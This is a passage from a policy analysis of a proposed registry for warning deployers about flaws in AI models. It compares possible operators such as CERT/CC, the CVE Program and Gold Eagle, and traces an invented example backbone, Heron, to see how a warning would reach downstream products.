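Companies already share software flaws in private groups. The software supplier Chainguard launched a coalition called Athena in June 2026 after two large banks asked for help fixing flaws that AI models had found. Members pool the flaws they find in open-source software and receive repaired versions before the flaws become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). By early July, Athena had processed more than 40,000 flaws. Its partners include Cisco and Cloudflare, so Athena is good evidence that early access attracts companies with large security teams, but weak evidence that it attracts small companies.

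If the registry gave embargoed details to every member, they would probably leak, as they did during the PHP embargo. Sharing them with only a few trusted companies would give the others less reason to join. Small members might receive only advance notice that a fix was coming and, once the flaw was public, a test.

Large customers could give companies another reason to register. Gazlay urged US agencies to require software bills of materials from their suppliers, and an agency or hospital could require registration in the same contract. This would reach small companies that pay little attention to security advisories but want to sell to the government. A law could require registration from reluctant companies with no such customers, although the EU's existing registers each cover only part of the market.

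Backbone developers could make registration a condition of use. This would be easy to enforce for a model behind an API, because the developer could suspend customers that did not comply. A similar rule in an open-weight licence would depend on users' honesty, because they may have downloaded their copy from a third party. Insurers could also offer a discount to customers that registered.

### Who could run it

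An operator needs the trust of finders and deployers, a way to reach them, and enough staff. The power to require entries would also help.

| Candidate | Power to require entries | Trust | Reach | Capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | None | Built up with researchers and vendors over decades | Mainly software vendors | Too few analysts for its new work, according to Moussouris |
| CVE Program | None over deployers | Widely used, but dependent on US funding | 502 numbering authorities in March | Under strain from record numbers of flaws |
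| Gold Eagle | None | Disputed | US agencies, infrastructure companies and AI developers | Preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases |
| AI information-sharing centre | None | Untested | Its future members | Still under discussion in February |
| Model hubs | Over their own users | Varies | Mainly open models | Already hold the files and many accounts |
| Regulators | Yes, within their field | Companies may fear penalties | The companies they supervise | Often collect records only once a year |

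CERT/CC has the most relevant experience, because it already looks for affected vendors and sends them reports under embargo. Moussouris doubts that it has the funding for enough analysts to support Gold Eagle, which uses VINCE to receive reports. A registry would add to their work. If each warning went to 1,000 deployers, and a fifth of them replied with a question that took 15 minutes to answer, the replies to one warning would take 50 hours. Two warnings a week would require about three full-time analysts.

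The CVE Program has wide reach, but it numbers flaws and publishes records, so confidential entries would be new to it. It is also very busy. Its members published 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They had published more than 67,000 in 2026 by mid-September, and forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). CISA now wants the program to improve its records instead of simply adding more. In August the program's board set up a small group to examine duplicates, credit and the division of responsibility when AI helps to find flaws.

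The CVE program nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, though a CISA official said in April 2026 that the money was secure. On 3 December 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, announced that it had joined CISA and MITRE, which runs the program, at the top level of the program's hierarchy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. This gives Europe a larger role in running the program, but in April ENISA had described its team as very small. For now, the program could more easily supply identifiers to a registry than run one.

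Gold Eagle began in July 2026 under an executive order President Trump signed in June. The White House (2026) promised it would give defenders prioritised information about threats and fixes. By August, CISA described it more modestly as software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the standard for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, which remains CISA's main tool for such disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

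Gold Eagle mainly concerns flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not flaws in AI models. But its participants include developers of open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, so it could expand to cover flaws in models. Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse would be valuable if it sent fixes to everyone affected, which would require knowing who they were. Senate Democrats have asked the Department of Homeland Security how it will get fixes to the right owners of state and local systems. Moussouris also objects that the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, has no experience coordinating disclosure and no relationships with the people who do it. Companies outside the US would have further reason to hesitate before giving it a list of their suppliers.

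A dedicated AI information-sharing centre might be a better fit, but the US government's planned one has been slow to appear. Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026, a CISA official said that discussions were continuing and that he didn't know when the centre would be ready (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Companies can already share AI vulnerabilities with the government through a voluntary process set out in a CISA playbook (2025), but this process doesn't provide a standing record of who uses which model.

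Hugging Face and other hubs could fill in much of the registry for open models from their own files, but they cannot see most closed products. Regulators can require companies to provide information, as the EU's financial supervisors do, but companies may disclose only what the law requires.

Each candidate lacks something important, so it would make sense to divide the work. Hubs could keep the entries for open models, hosts could keep lists of their API customers, and CERT/CC or a similar coordinator could hold the confidential entries. When a flaw appeared, the coordinator would ask each of them to search its own records and forward the warning. No single theft would expose every product. But the coordinator would depend on the others to respond quickly, and it could lose track of a chain that passed from one organisation's records to another's.

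### The Heron flaw without a registry

Simpler methods may reach many of the same deployers. Suppose the developer of Heron 2.1, the invented backbone in the lookup example, has published its weights. The model skips any paragraph with faint dots printed over it, and four products need a warning: Heron-Law, a fine-tuned model for contracts; Docket, a document-analysis service that runs Duet, a merged model; the legal-research assistant, which calls Docket; and Claimlens, which calls Heron through Nimbus, a reseller.

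| Product | Public advisory matched against its AIBOM | Notice passed down contracts | Customer lists of Heron's hosts | Subscription to Heron warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Law | Yes | Only if its maker has a contract with Heron's developer | No, if its maker only downloaded the weights | Yes, if its maker enrols |
| Docket | Only if it can trace Duet to Heron | No, because a volunteer published Duet | No | Only if it can trace Duet to Heron |
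| Legal-research assistant | Only if Docket reveals its backbone | Only if Docket hears of the flaw and passes it on | No | Only if Docket reveals its backbone |
| Claimlens | Yes | Yes, through Nimbus | Yes, from Nimbus | Yes, if its maker enrols |

A public advisory makes a registry unnecessary if the warning can wait until publication and deployers know which models their products are built on and check for new advisories. Software companies' customers often have tools that do this checking. Scality (2026), which sells data-storage software, began assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its software after customers asked for them, because their scanners and repair schedules rely on those numbers. But these tools only help if flaws get numbers. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI, but only 126 had led to published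 CVE records, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Some of the findings may not have needed a number, and others may have been awaiting a fix. Flaws in a model's behaviour are even less likely to get a CVE number.

Warnings passed from seller to customer under contract are enough if every link in the supply chain is a sale and every seller has agreed to forward them. They can go out under embargo, and no central body needs to know who the customers are. In the Heron case, they reach Claimlens but not Docket, whose model came from a volunteer who has no obligation to forward them.

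Customer lists are enough, without a registry, for a model that companies can use only through its developer or a few resellers. The developer's and resellers' records of calls to the model are more accurate than what deployers would enter on a form. A central registry of the same customers would add cost and create another target for thieves. Once the weights are public, though, customer lists leave out everyone who runs their own copy.

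Subscriptions like those Majumdar and colleagues describe can replace a registry for deployers who know their backbone and are willing to enrol. If Duet's public page names Heron as a parent, Docket can subscribe to warnings about both models. The service could also follow the public tags automatically, so that Duet's subscribers would receive warnings about Heron too.

The assistant is the hardest case. Docket may tell a coordinator in confidence that it uses Duet but refuse to tell its customers. The assistant's maker can tell the coordinator only that it uses Docket. A coordinator with both entries can connect the assistant to Heron. It can then warn the assistant's maker without revealing that Docket uses Duet, by describing only the attack and how to block it. None of the four alternatives can do this unless Docket cooperates when the flaw appears.

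How often this matters depends on how many deployers all the alternatives miss. Suppose advisories reach 40 per cent of deployers, customer lists 30 per cent and subscriptions 20 per cent. If the three work independently, 66 per cent of deployers hear from at least one, and a registry that reached half of the rest would add 17 percentage points. But the same careful companies may use all three. If everyone on the customer and subscription lists also reads the advisories, the three together reach only 40 per cent, and the same registry would add 30 points. After the next serious flaw in a widely used backbone, a coordinator could find out which case is closer to the truth by asking deployers how they first heard about the flaw.
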